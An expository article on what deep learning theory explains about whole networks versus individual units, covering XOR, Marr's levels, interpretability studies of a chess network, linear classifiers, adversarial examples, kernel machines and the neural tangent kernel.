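# What deep learning theory explains about whole networks, and what remains opaque about their individual units

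## What is there to understand in a deep network?

A deep neural network is a mathematical function made of many simple elements, called units or neurons, arranged in layers. Each layer turns the previous layer's numbers into new ones, and the last layer gives the output, such as a label for an image, a move in a game, or the next word of a text. Training adjusts the network until its outputs fit a set of examples. In 2012 a deep network won the ImageNet image-recognition contest by a large margin, and the method has since spread through most of artificial intelligence, including the large language models behind ChatGPT and Claude.

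Researchers study deep networks in two ways. They can study the whole network, asking which functions it can compute, what it can learn, where it fails and how training proceeds. They can also study individual units, asking what each one responds to and what it contributes. Answering either set of questions leaves much of the other unanswered, partly because of how the units fit together.

### From one unit to a network

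A single unit does very little. Kriegeskorte (2015), in *Deep Neural Networks*, writes all of its work in two equations:

$$z = b + \sum_i w_i x_i, \qquad y = f(z)$$

The $x_i$ are the unit's inputs, the $w_i$ are its weights, and $b$ is a constant called the bias. The unit adds the weighted inputs and the bias, then passes the sum through a fixed nonlinear function $f$ to produce its activation $y$. A common choice is the rectified linear function, $f(z) = \max(0, z)$, which leaves positive sums unchanged and sets negative ones to zero.

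The earliest model units, from 1943, used a threshold instead, outputting 1 if the sum was large enough and 0 otherwise. Such a unit is a linear classifier, which decides by the sign of one weighted sum of the input variables. With two input variables, this amounts to drawing a straight line and giving one answer on each side.

Some tasks defeat every such line. The standard example is XOR ("exclusive or"), where two inputs are each 0 or 1 and the answer should be 1 exactly when they differ. Plot the four cases as the corners of a square, and the two corners with answer 1 sit diagonally opposite each other, so no straight line separates them from the other two. A layer of two rectified linear units between input and output solves the problem:

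$$h_1 = \max(0,\, x_1 + x_2), \qquad h_2 = \max(0,\, x_1 + x_2 - 1), \qquad y = h_1 - 2h_2$$

If both inputs are 0, both units output 0 and so does the network. If exactly one input is 1, then $h_1 = 1$, $h_2 = 0$ and the output is 1. If both are 1, then $h_1 = 2$, $h_2 = 1$ and the output is 0.

Larger networks repeat the pattern. If the weights of all the units in a layer are the rows of a matrix $W$ and their biases form a vector $b$, the layer computes $h = f(Wx + b)$, where the nonlinearity $f$ acts on each entry separately. The vector $h$ holds the layer's activations and is the input to the next layer. Without $f$, two layers would compute $W_2(W_1 x) = (W_2 W_1)x$, which is one layer with a different matrix, and a hundred layers would reduce to one in the same way. With $f$, even one intermediate layer can approximate any continuous function if it has enough units, so what a particular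 network does depends on its weights, and an observer can infer almost nothing about it from the general design.

The XOR weights above came from a person with a pencil. Nobody sets the weights of a large network that way. Training starts from random values and measures the network's error on the examples with a single number, the loss $\mathcal{L}(\theta)$, where $\theta$ stands for all the weights and biases together. It then repeats one small step many times:

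$$\theta^{(t+1)} = \theta^{(t)} - \eta\, \nabla \mathcal{L}(\theta^{(t)})$$

The gradient $\nabla \mathcal{L}$ lists how fast the loss would rise if each weight increased slightly. Gradient descent moves the weights in the opposite direction to the gradient, by an amount that the learning rate $\eta$ controls. The backpropagation algorithm computes the whole gradient efficiently by working backward from the output layer. Kriegeskorte explains that hard thresholds do not suit gradient descent because a small change in a weight usually leaves a thresholded output unchanged, so the gradient gives no direction in which to move.

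A kernel machine makes predictions by comparing a new input with its training examples. It scores the similarity of two inputs with a kernel, a function $K(x, z)$ that equals an inner product in some feature space. Its prediction for a new input $x$ is $\sum_i \alpha_i K(x, x_i)$, a sum over the training examples $x_i$ with a learned coefficient $\alpha_i$ for each. Linear classifiers and kernel machines are useful comparisons for deep networks because mathematicians have a nearly complete theory of both.

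### Why a fully visible network can still be opaque

Anyone who has a network's files can inspect all of it. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) stresses that this is unusual among complex systems, since the equations that govern learning are explicit and an experimenter can record every weight, activation and gradient. Neuroscientists have no comparable access to a brain. The paper describes the obstacle to understanding networks as "not *opacity*, but *complexity*".

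"Opacity" can mean concealment, but more commonly a network is called opaque when nobody can turn the complete record of what happens inside it into an account that a person can follow. Complexity is enough to make it so. Lillicrap and Kording (2019), in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, point out that fewer than 100 lines of code can define a network that learns to recognise objects, while millions of weights hold what it has learned after training. Students can understand the code, but an expert asked how the trained network tells a cat from a dog can only point to the weights and the elementary operations. The philosopher Mcneill (2022), in *Interpreting opacity*, asks which explanation people still lack if they know everything that goes on inside a network.

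### Marr's levels, with a chess program as the example

The neuroscientist David Marr offered a vocabulary for answering this question. *From Understanding Computation to Understanding Neural Circuitry* (Marr and Poggio, 1976) proposed four nearly independent levels for describing a nervous system, and Marr later worked with three. The computational level describes the problem a system solves, the algorithmic level describes the representations and procedures it uses, and the implementation level describes how physical or numerical machinery carries out those procedures.

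A conventional, hand-written chess program can be described at three levels. At the computational level, it receives a position and returns a move that should help win the game. At the algorithmic level, it might look up stored openings, then search every line of play three moves deep and score the resulting positions by counting material, with 3 points for a knight and 5 for a rook. At the implementation level, it is compiled code running on a processor. An opponent who wants to beat the program needs the algorithmic description, because a program that searches three moves deep will miss a trap that takes four moves to spring. The opponent couldn't learn of that weakness from the rules of chess or a wiring diagram of the processor.

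Different algorithms can carry out the same computation. *From Computational Theory to Psychology and Neurophysiology* (Marr, 1976) gives the example of the Fourier transform, which splits a signal into frequencies. The mathematics is the same whether a digital computer runs the fast Fourier transform or a laser and photographic plates do the job optically. But in *Vision* (1982), Marr conceded that the choice of algorithm depends on the hardware as well as on the task.

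The outer two levels of a trained network are well understood, because people wrote down the training objective and chose the arithmetic of the layers. *Understanding Artificial Neural Networks* (Guest, Nuñez Hernández and Blokpoel, 2026) refers to these levels when it argues that experts do understand networks, having designed and built them. But *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (Ku, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) points out that no programmer specifies the middle level, a language model's algorithms and representations, because these emerge from training.

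Treating the sequence of matrix multiplications as the algorithm is a trivial application of Marr's scheme, according to *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (2024), because it leaves out what the activations represent and what procedure the arithmetic amounts to. Marr's levels can also cause confusion because they can describe the learning process. When Hamrick and Mohamed's *Levels of Analysis for Machine Learning* (2020) discusses a game-playing network, the algorithmic level is the learning algorithm that trained it. People already know that algorithm, but knowing how a network learned chess is not enough to know how it picks a move.

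Leela Chess Zero is a strong chess engine that normally combines a neural network with an explicit search through future positions. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) removed the search and studied the network alone, which has 15 layers and 109 million weights and biases and still plays at a high level. They wanted to know whether it relies only on patterns in the current position or also computes future moves. The code doesn't show which, so they collected about 22,500 puzzles that this network solves and a weaker one does not, and intervened on the stronger network's activations.

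The network keeps a separate vector of activations for each square of the board, so the researchers could copy the activations for one square from a run on a slightly altered puzzle into a run on the original. When they did this in a middle layer for the destination square of the player's second move, the probability of the correct first move fell by the equivalent of a drop from 50% to 13%. Apart from the altered square and the destination of the first move, the most influential of the other squares produced the equivalent of a drop from 50% to about 37%. The researchers also trained a probe, a simple readout of the activations, that recovered the second move with 92% accuracy. This is good evidence of look-ahead on hard tactical puzzles, but the researchers do not extend it to every position. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) later traced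 information about positions up to seven moves ahead, with large differences from one position to another. The description of the network's algorithm is still a sketch, far too incomplete to rewrite as a program.

### Two gaps

The complaint that nobody knows how neural networks work can mean two things. One is that researchers have characterised how a network behaves as a whole but cannot say what role a particular unit plays. The other is that they know the arithmetic of every unit but cannot work out what thousands of them do together.

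Even a network small enough to print on a page can have behaviour that is easy to describe and measure but units that are hard to explain. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit research group, trained a collection of such networks, called *AlgZoo*, on simple tasks. One of them reads ten random numbers in sequence and reports the position of the second largest. It has 16 hidden units and 432 weights, and it is right 95.3% of the time. ARC could say what five of the units do. One approximately stores the largest number so far, leaving out the most recent. Most of the other eleven have dense connections to one another, and ARC could not assign them roles. ARC also built a network by hand that does the task with 99% accuracy using 22 hidden units, but this did not show how the trained network works, because most of the trained network's units could not be matched to units in the hand-built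 one.

All 432 of the network's weights are available, and the arithmetic at each step is elementary. ARC asked for an estimate of the network's accuracy, deduced from those weights, that is at least as good as running the network on random inputs and counting mistakes with the same computing effort. It had no such estimate and said that finding one would be a major research breakthrough. The deduction does work for a related network with 10 weights, where the signs and sizes of the weights imply an error rate of about 1 in 13,000, very close to the measured rate. The largest network that ARC believed it more or less fully understood had 32 weights. Networks this small are already hard to understand, so size cannot be the whole explanation of opacity.

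Marr compared the step from parts to wholes to thermodynamics, which describes heat without a wave equation for each particle. The comparison is encouraging because physicists can predict the pressure of a gas without following any molecule. But Lillicrap and Kording argue that it has a limit for brains, since the atoms in a gas are interchangeable and each cell in a brain may be unique. Units in a trained network also have their own weights, so a theory that averages over them could be right about the whole network without explaining what any individual unit does.

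### What would count as understanding

We can reasonably test whether someone understands a network in at least three ways, by asking whether they can predict its behaviour, predict the effect of changing it, or give a short description of it that another person can use.

Predicting a network's output should count as understanding only if the prediction comes from something other than running the network, which predicts the output perfectly but explains nothing. Ku and colleagues describe a good example, in which McCoy and colleagues reasoned only from the fact that language models are trained to predict the next piece of text, without knowing what any individual unit does. They argued that such a model should do better when the correct answer is a common string, even on tasks where frequency is irrelevant. GPT-4, a model from 2023, counted the letters in a list with 97% accuracy when the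 answer was 30 and 17% when it was 29, presumably because 30 appears more often in writing.

The knowledge needed to predict the effect of a change to a network depends on the change. Predicting what happens after deleting a unit requires looking inside the network. Lillicrap and Kording argue that for getting the system to do a new task, it is more useful to know the learning rule, the architecture and the loss function than the trained weights, which are of little use beyond the task they already perform.

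Of the three, a short description is the hardest to achieve for large networks. Lillicrap and Kording think a description must be compact to give what people would call meaningful understanding. In their example, tic-tac-toe has 255,168 possible games, but three rules are enough to play it without ever losing, while nobody has found a comparable set of rules for Go. They suspect that many capable networks have no short description, because the world those networks learned from is full of arbitrary facts, such as what balloons are made of. That seems right for the stored facts, but it is less clear for the procedures that use them, since look-ahead in chess can be stated in one sentence.

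A network can also have more than one short description. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) returns to XOR, using a small trained network instead of the hand-built one above. It tests two arrangements of logic gates as explanations, looking for where each gate could be located in the activations. It finds 159 perfect matches, including some for each arrangement, so even the full set of weights was not enough to choose between them. Sometimes a higher-level description can reconcile different explanations. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) examines networks trained on clock-style addition and identifies one abstract algorithm common to circuits that had looked quite different to earlier researchers.

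A correct description of a network can still fail to predict its output, as the chess network shows. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek, 2025) applied the network's output stage to its intermediate layers to see which move each layer ranked highest. In 8,648 puzzles, the correct move ranked first at an intermediate layer but not in the final output. The look-ahead mechanism was working normally in these positions. Many of the solutions involved sacrificing a piece, but the later layers shifted toward safer play, and the final choice was a quiet move in 68.3% of cases. Someone who knew only that the network looks ahead would have mispredicted its choice. Pushing the activations away from safe play made the network return the correct move in 71.7% of the puzzles it had got wrong.

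## How well do we understand linear classifiers and kernel machines?

Mathematicians can prove which tasks a linear classifier can do, how many mistakes it may make while learning, and how many examples it needs. Its individual weights are harder to interpret than they look, even though it has no hidden units and its calculation can be written on one line.

### What theory proves about a linear classifier

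A linear classifier with $d$ input variables predicts a label of $+1$ or $-1$ by the rule

$$\hat y = \operatorname{sign}(w \cdot x + b), \qquad w \cdot x = \sum_{i=1}^{d} w_i x_i$$

The boundary between the two answers is the set of inputs for which $w \cdot x + b = 0$. With more than two input variables, this boundary is a flat surface.

The perceptron algorithm, which Frank Rosenblatt introduced in 1958, learns the weights from examples. It starts with every weight at zero, takes the examples one at a time, and changes the weights only when they give the wrong label. It then replaces $w$ with $w + yx$, where $y$ is the correct label, which moves the score for that example toward the correct side. The constant $b$ can be treated as the weight of an extra input variable that always equals 1, so the same rule updates it.

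The number of mistakes depends on the margin, the distance from the boundary to the nearest example. Different boundaries can separate the same examples with different margins, and the textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) defines the margin of a dataset as the largest that any of them achieves. If that margin is $\gamma$ and no input vector is longer than $R$, the number of mistakes $M$ obeys a bound that Novikoff proved in 1962:

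$$M \le \left(\frac{R}{\gamma}\right)^2$$

*Perceptron Mistake Bounds* (Mohri and Rostamizadeh, 2013) gives a version of the proof, which is short. Let $u$ be a weight vector of length 1 that achieves the margin. Each mistake adds $yx$ to $w$, which raises $u \cdot w$ by at least $\gamma$, so after $M$ mistakes $u \cdot w$ is at least $M\gamma$. Each mistake also raises the squared length of $w$ by at most $R^2$, because the algorithm makes a correction only when $y(w \cdot x)$ is zero or negative. The length of $w$ is therefore at most $R\sqrt{M}$. Since $u \cdot w$ cannot exceed the length of $w$, we have $M\gamma \le R\sqrt{M}$, which rearranges to the bound.

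With $R = 1$ and $\gamma = 0.1$, the perceptron makes at most 100 mistakes, regardless of the number of examples, their order, or the number of input variables. This bound assumes that some linear boundary separates the examples. Mohri and Rostamizadeh also give bounds for data that no linear boundary separates, and these grow with the amount by which examples fall short of the margin.

XOR is a task with no separating boundary, as the picture of the square in the previous section showed. Noguer i Alonso and Pacheco Aznar (2026), in *The Mathematics of AI Winters*, set out the algebraic proof, which goes back to Minsky and Papert's 1969 book *Perceptrons*. A linear classifier that solved XOR would need a negative score for $(0,0)$ and $(1,1)$ and a positive score for $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$:

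$$b < 0, \qquad w_1 + b > 0, \qquad w_2 + b > 0, \qquad w_1 + w_2 + b < 0$$

Adding the two middle inequalities gives $w_1 + w_2 + 2b > 0$, so $w_1 + w_2 + b > -b$. Since $b$ is negative, $-b$ is positive, so the score for $(1,1)$ must also be positive, which contradicts the last inequality. A linear classifier can get three of the four cases right but not all four, even with more data or longer training.

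XOR is also an example of a general limit. With $d$ input variables, linear classifiers can assign every possible combination of labels to some set of $d + 1$ points, but not to any set of $d + 2$ points. Their VC (Vapnik-Chervonenkis) dimension is therefore $d + 1$. The upper limit follows from Radon's theorem: any $d + 2$ points can be divided into two groups that span overlapping regions. A linear classifier that separated the groups would have to give both labels to a point in the overlap. For XOR, $d = 2$ and the four points form a square, so the overlap is the centre, where the diagonals cross.

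The VC dimension also determines how much data is enough. A learner needs a number of examples roughly proportional to $d$ to come close to the error rate of the best linear classifier, whatever the source of the data. Halving the permitted gap between the two error rates quadruples that number. None of these results requires examining individual weights.

### Why a weight can mislead

*On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* (Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues, 2013) showed that even the best possible linear classifier can give a large weight to an input variable that carries no information about the answer. The paper deals with brain recordings, where a surgeon who relied on the weights to decide where to cut might remove the wrong tissue.

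Suppose that a researcher wants to detect a brain signal $s$ with two sensors. One sensor picks up the signal together with interference $n$ from the patient's heartbeat, and the other picks up only the interference:

$$x_1 = s + n, \qquad x_2 = n$$

The best rule is to subtract the second sensor's reading from the first, since $x_1 - x_2 = s$ exactly. Its weights are $(1, -1)$, so the sensor that carries no signal gets a weight equal in magnitude to that of the sensor that does. Statisticians call a variable like $x_2$ a suppressor, because it improves the prediction by cancelling noise in another variable.

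The uninformative variable can even get the larger weight. In another example from the same paper, the averages of two classes differ in $x_1$ but not in $x_2$, and the noise in the two variables is correlated. The correlation with the class label is 0.83 for $x_1$ and only 0.04 for $x_2$. The best linear classifier raises the correlation to 0.92 by giving $x_2$ twice as much weight as $x_1$.

For linear models there is a remedy. If $\Sigma_x$ is the matrix of covariances between the input variables, Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues recommend looking at

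$$a \propto \Sigma_x w$$

instead of $w$. Each entry of $a$ is proportional to the covariance between one input variable and the classifier's output. In the heartbeat example the output is $s$, which varies together with $x_1$ but is unrelated to $x_2$, so $a$ is proportional to $(1, 0)$ and the misleading weight disappears.

The remedy uses $\Sigma_x$, which describes the data and cannot be recovered from the weights. Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2024) conclude in *Explainable AI needs formalization* that nobody can interpret even a simple model unambiguously without knowing how its data arose. The same weights could cancel noise in one dataset and combine two independent pieces of evidence in another. In their example, a disease is related to blood pressure but not to age. Blood pressure changes with age, so a good model may use age to correct the reading. Similarly, a hiring model that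 gives weight to an applicant's sex might be using sex to predict performance or removing the effect of sex from another variable.

Deleting $x_2$ and measuring how much the predictions worsen does not show whether $x_2$ carries the signal. The predictions would worsen if it did, but they also worsen because the classifier can no longer remove the heartbeat. The weight of $-1$ correctly describes how the classifier uses $x_2$, but it does not show that $x_2$ is related to $s$. Many popular methods for explaining more complicated models have the same weakness, including LIME and integrated gradients, which score the importance of each input variable. Some gradient-based methods return $w$ itself when the model is linear.

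The examples prove that uninformative variables can have large weights, but they don't show how common this is. Its frequency depends on the strength and structure of the noise. In partly simulated recordings from the surface of the brain, high weights on uninformative variables were unlikely in most cases. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) nevertheless argues that such examples refute the common belief that linear models are easy to interpret.

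Lipton (2016) had already argued in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* that whether the belief is false depends on what "interpret" means. A model is simulatable if a person can work through its whole calculation in a reasonable time. It is decomposable if every input, weight and step has an intuitive explanation, and algorithmically transparent if people understand the procedure that trained it. Linear models do well on algorithmic transparency because mathematicians know the shape of the error surface and can prove that training converges to a unique solution. But a linear model with enough input variables is not simulatable. At ten seconds per multiplication, a person would need about 28 hours to compute one prediction from 10,000 variables. Lipton suggests that a compact neural network could be more transparent than such a model.

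Linear models can also fail to be decomposable. To match a deep network's accuracy, they often need heavily engineered input variables, and a weight on such a variable is no easier to explain than the variable itself. Even with familiar inputs, a weight depends on which other variables the model includes. In Lipton's example, the association between vaccination and flu risk can be positive or negative depending on whether the model also includes old age, infancy and immune deficiency.

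### How many small changes can defeat a linear classifier

A linear classifier's weights do allow an exact prediction of one way in which it will fail. Suppose that an attacker may change every input variable by at most $\varepsilon$. Changing variable $i$ moves the score by at most $\varepsilon |w_i|$, and the attacker achieves this by moving the variable up where its weight is positive and down where it is negative. The largest possible change in the score is therefore

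$$\max_{|\eta_i| \le \varepsilon} w \cdot \eta = \varepsilon \sum_{i=1}^{d} |w_i|$$

If a classifier has 10,000 weights, each of size 0.01, the absolute weights add up to 100, so changing every input variable by $\varepsilon$ can move the score by $100\varepsilon$. When the variables are each $+1$ or $-1$, with signs unrelated to those of the weights, a typical score is only about 1 in size. An attacker who changes each variable by 0.02 can move the score by 2, enough to reverse a typical decision.

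Random changes of the same size are almost harmless because they mostly cancel. If a coin toss decided the sign of each change, the score would typically move by about $\varepsilon \times 0.01 \times \sqrt{10{,}000} = \varepsilon$, a hundredth of the worst case. A classifier can tolerate a lot of ordinary noise and still be easy to fool deliberately.

This calculation comes from Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. An adversarial example is an input altered slightly to cause a mistake. They tested the calculation on a linear classifier that distinguishes handwritten 3s from 7s, with pixel values between 0 and 1. The classifier misclassified 1.6% of ordinary images. It misclassified 99% after they changed each pixel by 0.25 in the worst direction, although people can still read digits altered this much.

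Deep networks are vulnerable too, and many researchers had blamed their extreme nonlinearity. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy argued the reverse, that deep networks are too linear. Designers choose units such as the rectified linear one because nearly linear behaviour makes training easier, and a network built from them may respond to small changes much as a linear classifier does. If so, an attacker can treat the gradient of the loss with respect to the input as though it were a weight vector and take a single step:

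$$\eta = \varepsilon \operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x \mathcal{L}(\theta, x, y)\big)$$

With changes of 0.25 per pixel, the single step made a deep network misclassify 89.4% of handwritten digits, with an average confidence of 97.6% in the wrong answers. In an illustration on photographs, the attack changed each colour value by only the smallest step in an ordinary 8-bit image file.

Goodfellow and colleagues also used the linear account to explain why an image that fools one model often fools another. If different networks all resemble the linear classifier for the same task, they should make the same mistakes. To test this, the researchers altered images to fool a deep network, then gave them to a linear model and to one that used radial basis functions, which respond only to inputs near particular points. When the deep network and the linear model were both wrong, they chose the same wrong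 digit 84.6% of the time. The deep network and the radial basis model agreed in 54.3% of the cases where both were wrong. The higher agreement with the linear model supports the linear account, but the radial basis model isn't linear and still agreed more than half of the time, which suggests that something else may contribute. The researchers attribute that agreement to a linear component in the radial basis model's behaviour, and they accept that their hypothesis does not explain all of the shared mistakes.

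The linear argument has held up better as an explanation of why deep networks are so easy to attack than as a complete description of their weakness. A deep network can learn some resistance. When Goodfellow and colleagues included altered images in the training, the error rate on such images fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. A linear classifier cannot learn comparable resistance, because its score changes at the same rate everywhere and cannot level off around the training examples. Later attacks take many small steps, recomputing the gradient after each one, and defeat networks trained only against the single-step attack. On a truly linear function the extra steps would gain nothing, since the first step already finds the worst case, so their success shows that curvature matters as well.

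The radial basis model made mistakes on 55.4% of the altered digits, but its average confidence in those mistakes was 1.2%, compared with 60.6% on ordinary test images. Its answers depend on how close an input is to particular points, and it has little confidence in any answer when the input is far from all of them. However, it generalises poorly.

### What a kernel machine learns

A kernel machine compares each input with its training examples. A common kernel is the Gaussian, $K(x, z) = \exp(-\|x - z\|^2 / 2\sigma^2)$, which is 1 for identical inputs and falls toward 0 as they move apart. Its feature space has infinitely many dimensions, so a linear classifier in that space would need infinitely many weights, too many to compute directly.

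The representer theorem removes the difficulty. Suppose that training looks for the function $f$ that minimises

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell\big(y_i, f(x_i)\big) + \Omega(\|f\|)$$

where $\ell$ measures the error on one example, $\|f\|$ is the length of the function's weight vector in the feature space, and $\Omega$ is a penalty that increases with that length. The theorem states that any solution is a kernel machine's usual sum over the training examples, $f(x) = \sum_i \alpha_i K(x, x_i)$.

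Noguer i Alonso and Pacheco Aznar's proof splits $f$ into a combination of the functions $K(\cdot, x_i)$ for the training examples and a piece perpendicular to all of them. The perpendicular piece equals zero at every training example, so it cannot reduce the error, but it makes $f$ longer, which increases the penalty. A solution therefore has no perpendicular piece. With 1,000 training examples, we only need to find 1,000 coefficients, even if the feature space is infinite-dimensional. *Mathematics of Data Science* (2026) describes this as a kind of dimensionality reduction.

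XOR shows the theorem at work. Write the two inputs as $-1$ and $+1$ instead of 0 and 1, and let the label $y$ be $+1$ when they differ and $-1$ when they match. Use the kernel $K(x, z) = (x \cdot z)^2$ and give each of the four training examples the coefficient $\alpha_i = y_i / 8$. To classify $(1, -1)$, compare it with all four examples. The kernel equals $2^2 = 4$ for the comparison with itself and $(-2)^2 = 4$ for the comparison with the opposite corner $(-1, 1)$. It equals 0 for the other two corners. Both of the matching corners have the label $+1$, so the output is

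$$f(1, -1) = \tfrac{1}{8} \cdot 4 + \tfrac{1}{8} \cdot 4 = 1$$

The same thing happens at every corner, because opposite corners always have the same label. The kernel machine solves XOR exactly.

This solution consists of four training examples and their coefficients, none of which corresponds to the idea that the inputs differ. That idea becomes visible only when the sum is simplified to $f(x) = -x_1 x_2$, which is positive when the inputs differ. The kernel's feature space includes the product $x_1 x_2$ as a dimension, and the boundary is flat in that space. A person can find this simplification because the problem is tiny, but a sum of 10,000 Gaussian functions has no obvious simplification.

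In some cases the coefficients have a clear meaning. In the kernel perceptron, as Mohri and Rostamizadeh describe it, each coefficient is the number of mistakes the algorithm made on one training example, with the sign of that example's label. On XOR, if a score of zero counts as a mistake, the algorithm makes one mistake on the first corner it sees and one on the first corner with the other label, then gets everything right. It ends with two nonzero coefficients, while the solution above has four. Both sets of coefficients define the same function, apart from a constant factor, because this kernel gives the same values for a corner and its opposite. Anyone using the coefficients to judge which examples mattered would therefore get a different answer from each set.

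This ambiguity does not arise with a Gaussian kernel and distinct training examples, because each function of this form then has only one set of coefficients. Such a machine can match any labels, including random ones. *Kernel methods in machine learning* notes that some training methods also set many coefficients to zero. With fewer examples to inspect, a kernel machine can offer what Lipton calls explanation by example, as a doctor does when justifying a treatment by citing similar cases. This is useful when a few similar cases dominate the sum, but when thousands contribute a little each, the list of cases is as hard to take in as a list of weights.

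### How eigenvalues predict a kernel machine's errors

Kernel ridge regression is a kernel machine that predicts numbers by minimising the squared error plus a penalty $\delta \|f\|^2$. Its theory provides more than worst-case guarantees. If we know the kernel, the data distribution and the target function, we can predict the average error on new inputs.

The calculation begins by dividing the kernel into independent patterns:

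$$K(x, z) = \sum_i \lambda_i\, \phi_i(x)\, \phi_i(z)$$

The functions $\phi_i$ are the kernel's eigenfunctions, and the numbers $\lambda_i$ are its eigenvalues. Both depend on the distribution of the inputs as well as the formula for $K$. The machine can learn an eigenfunction from few examples if its eigenvalue is large. The target function is a combination of the same eigenfunctions, $f^*(x) = \sum_i v_i \phi_i(x)$, so it is easy to learn if most of its weight lies on those with large eigenvalues.

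For the XOR kernel and four equally likely corners, the decomposition is $K(x, z) = 2 + 2(x_1 x_2)(z_1 z_2)$. The constant function and the product $x_1 x_2$ both have eigenvalue 2, while $x_1$ and $x_2$ have eigenvalue 0. The kernel machine can learn the XOR target, $-x_1 x_2$, because it is a multiple of $x_1 x_2$. But it could never learn to output the first input, $x_1$, however many examples it had, even though that task is trivial for any linear classifier.

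With $n$ training examples, the theory finds a threshold $\kappa$ that satisfies

$$\sum_i \frac{\lambda_i}{\lambda_i + \kappa} + \frac{\delta}{\kappa} = n$$

and gives each pattern a learnability $L_i = \lambda_i / (\lambda_i + \kappa)$, which lies between 0 and 1. The machine learns nearly all of a pattern whose eigenvalue is far above $\kappa$ and almost none of one whose eigenvalue is far below it. The learnabilities add up to at most $n$, so $n$ examples are like a budget that the patterns share according to their eigenvalues. More examples lower the threshold and bring more patterns within reach. If the labels contain random noise of variance $\sigma^2$, the predicted mean squared error on new examples is

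$$E \approx \frac{\sum_i (1 - L_i)^2 v_i^2 + \sigma^2}{1 - \frac{1}{n}\sum_i L_i^2}$$

The numerator is the sum of the noise and the parts of the target that the machine has not learned. The denominator makes the error larger, because the machine partly fits both as if they were patterns it could learn.

A simple case shows how accurate the formula can be. Let $p$ independent Gaussian input variables have equal eigenvalues, with fewer examples than variables and a negligible penalty. Every learnability is then $n/p$. After subtracting the noise in the new labels themselves, which no method could predict, the error is

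$$\|w^*\|^2 \left(1 - \frac{n}{p}\right) + \sigma^2\, \frac{n}{p - n}$$

where $w^*$ holds the true weights. Noguer i Alonso and Pacheco Aznar quote the same result from work by Hastie and colleagues on ordinary linear regression. For 100 examples and 400 variables, it predicts an error of 0.750 times $\|w^*\|^2$ plus 0.333 times $\sigma^2$. The formula is exact only in the limit of very large $n$ and $p$, but the true averages for this finite case can be calculated too, and they are 0.750 and 0.334.

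Real data are less tidy, so the theory has to be tested on them by experiment. Simon and colleagues present one such test for the neural tangent kernel, which is derived from a neural network. The predicted test performance closely matches the measured performance. They note that the theory can handle any target function if it accounts for the structure of the input data. The theory also explains why kernel machines tend to learn simple functions first. On realistic data, these functions tend to have the large eigenvalues.

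To use the formula, researchers need the eigenvalues and the target's coefficients $v_i$. They can estimate the eigenvalues from unlabelled inputs, but they need labels to estimate the coefficients, and in practice they don't know the target in advance. The predicted error is an average over new inputs and random choices of training set. It doesn't include the coefficients $\alpha_i$ of a particular trained machine, so it can't predict that machine's answer to a particular input, which researchers can find only by computing the sum.

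## When does a deep network behave like a kernel machine?

A deep network behaves like a kernel machine when training changes its outputs a lot while barely changing its weights. The theory in the previous section then applies to it almost unchanged. Very wide networks can train this way, and so can small ones whose outputs are multiplied by a large constant. The networks that do best on images don't train this way, because their weights change enough to alter what the units respond to.

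### How a network's gradients define a kernel

Let $f(x;\theta)$ be the output of a network with weights $\theta$, and let $\theta_0$ be the random weights at the start of training. While the weights stay close to $\theta_0$, a first-order expansion approximates the output:

$$f(x;\theta) \approx f(x;\theta_0) + \nabla_\theta f(x;\theta_0)\cdot(\theta - \theta_0)$$

The right-hand side is a linear model with one feature for every weight in the network, namely the rate at which the output changes with that weight. It is linear in the weights but can still be highly nonlinear in $x$. Its kernel is the inner product of these features for two inputs:

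$$K(x,z) = \nabla_\theta f(x;\theta_0)\cdot\nabla_\theta f(z;\theta_0)$$

The neural tangent kernel (NTK) is large for inputs $x$ and $z$ when the weight changes that raise the network's output for $x$ also raise it for $z$.

To see how the kernel governs training, suppose that gradient descent takes infinitely small steps, so that $d\theta/dt = -\nabla\mathcal{L}$, and that the loss is half the sum of the squared errors. The chain rule gives the rate of change of the output for any input $x$:

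$$\frac{d f(x)}{dt} = -\sum_{i=1}^{n} K_t(x, x_i)\,\big(f(x_i) - y_i\big)$$

Each training example changes the output for $x$ in proportion to both its error and its similarity to $x$. The equation is exact for any differentiable network, as long as $K_t$ uses the gradients at the current weights. $K_t$ generally changes with the weights, which makes the equation very hard to solve.

If the kernel stays fixed, the equation becomes linear and has an explicit solution. When training ends, the prediction is

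$$f_\infty(x) = f_0(x) + \sum_{i=1}^{n} \alpha_i K(x,x_i), \qquad \alpha = \mathbf{K}^{-1}(y - f_0)$$

where $\mathbf{K}$ is the matrix of kernel values between training examples and $f_0$ is the output of the untrained network. Apart from that starting output, this is kernel ridge regression with the penalty reduced to zero.

The eigenvalues of $\mathbf{K}$ also set the speed of learning, since the error along an eigenvector with eigenvalue $\lambda$ shrinks as $e^{-\lambda t}$. In *Neural Tangent Kernel*, Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler (2018) computed the leading eigenvalues for 512 handwritten digits using a very wide network. The largest was 0.0457, for a pattern that is almost constant across the digits, and the next was 0.00108. A network with this kernel would correct its average output about 42 times faster than it would learn the first pattern that distinguishes digits.

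### Why a very wide network keeps its kernel

A network with one layer of $m$ hidden units shows why width matters:

$$f(x) = \frac{1}{\sqrt m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} a_j \max(0,\, w_j\cdot x)$$

Taking the gradient with respect to every $a_j$ and $w_j$ gives the kernel

$$K(x,z) = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\Big[\max(0, w_j\cdot x)\max(0, w_j\cdot z) + a_j^2\, s_j(x)\, s_j(z)\,(x\cdot z)\Big]$$

where $s_j(x)$ is 1 if unit $j$ is active on $x$ and 0 otherwise. The kernel is an average over the units. With enough of them it hardly depends on the particular random weights, just as the average of many dice rolls hardly depends on any one roll.

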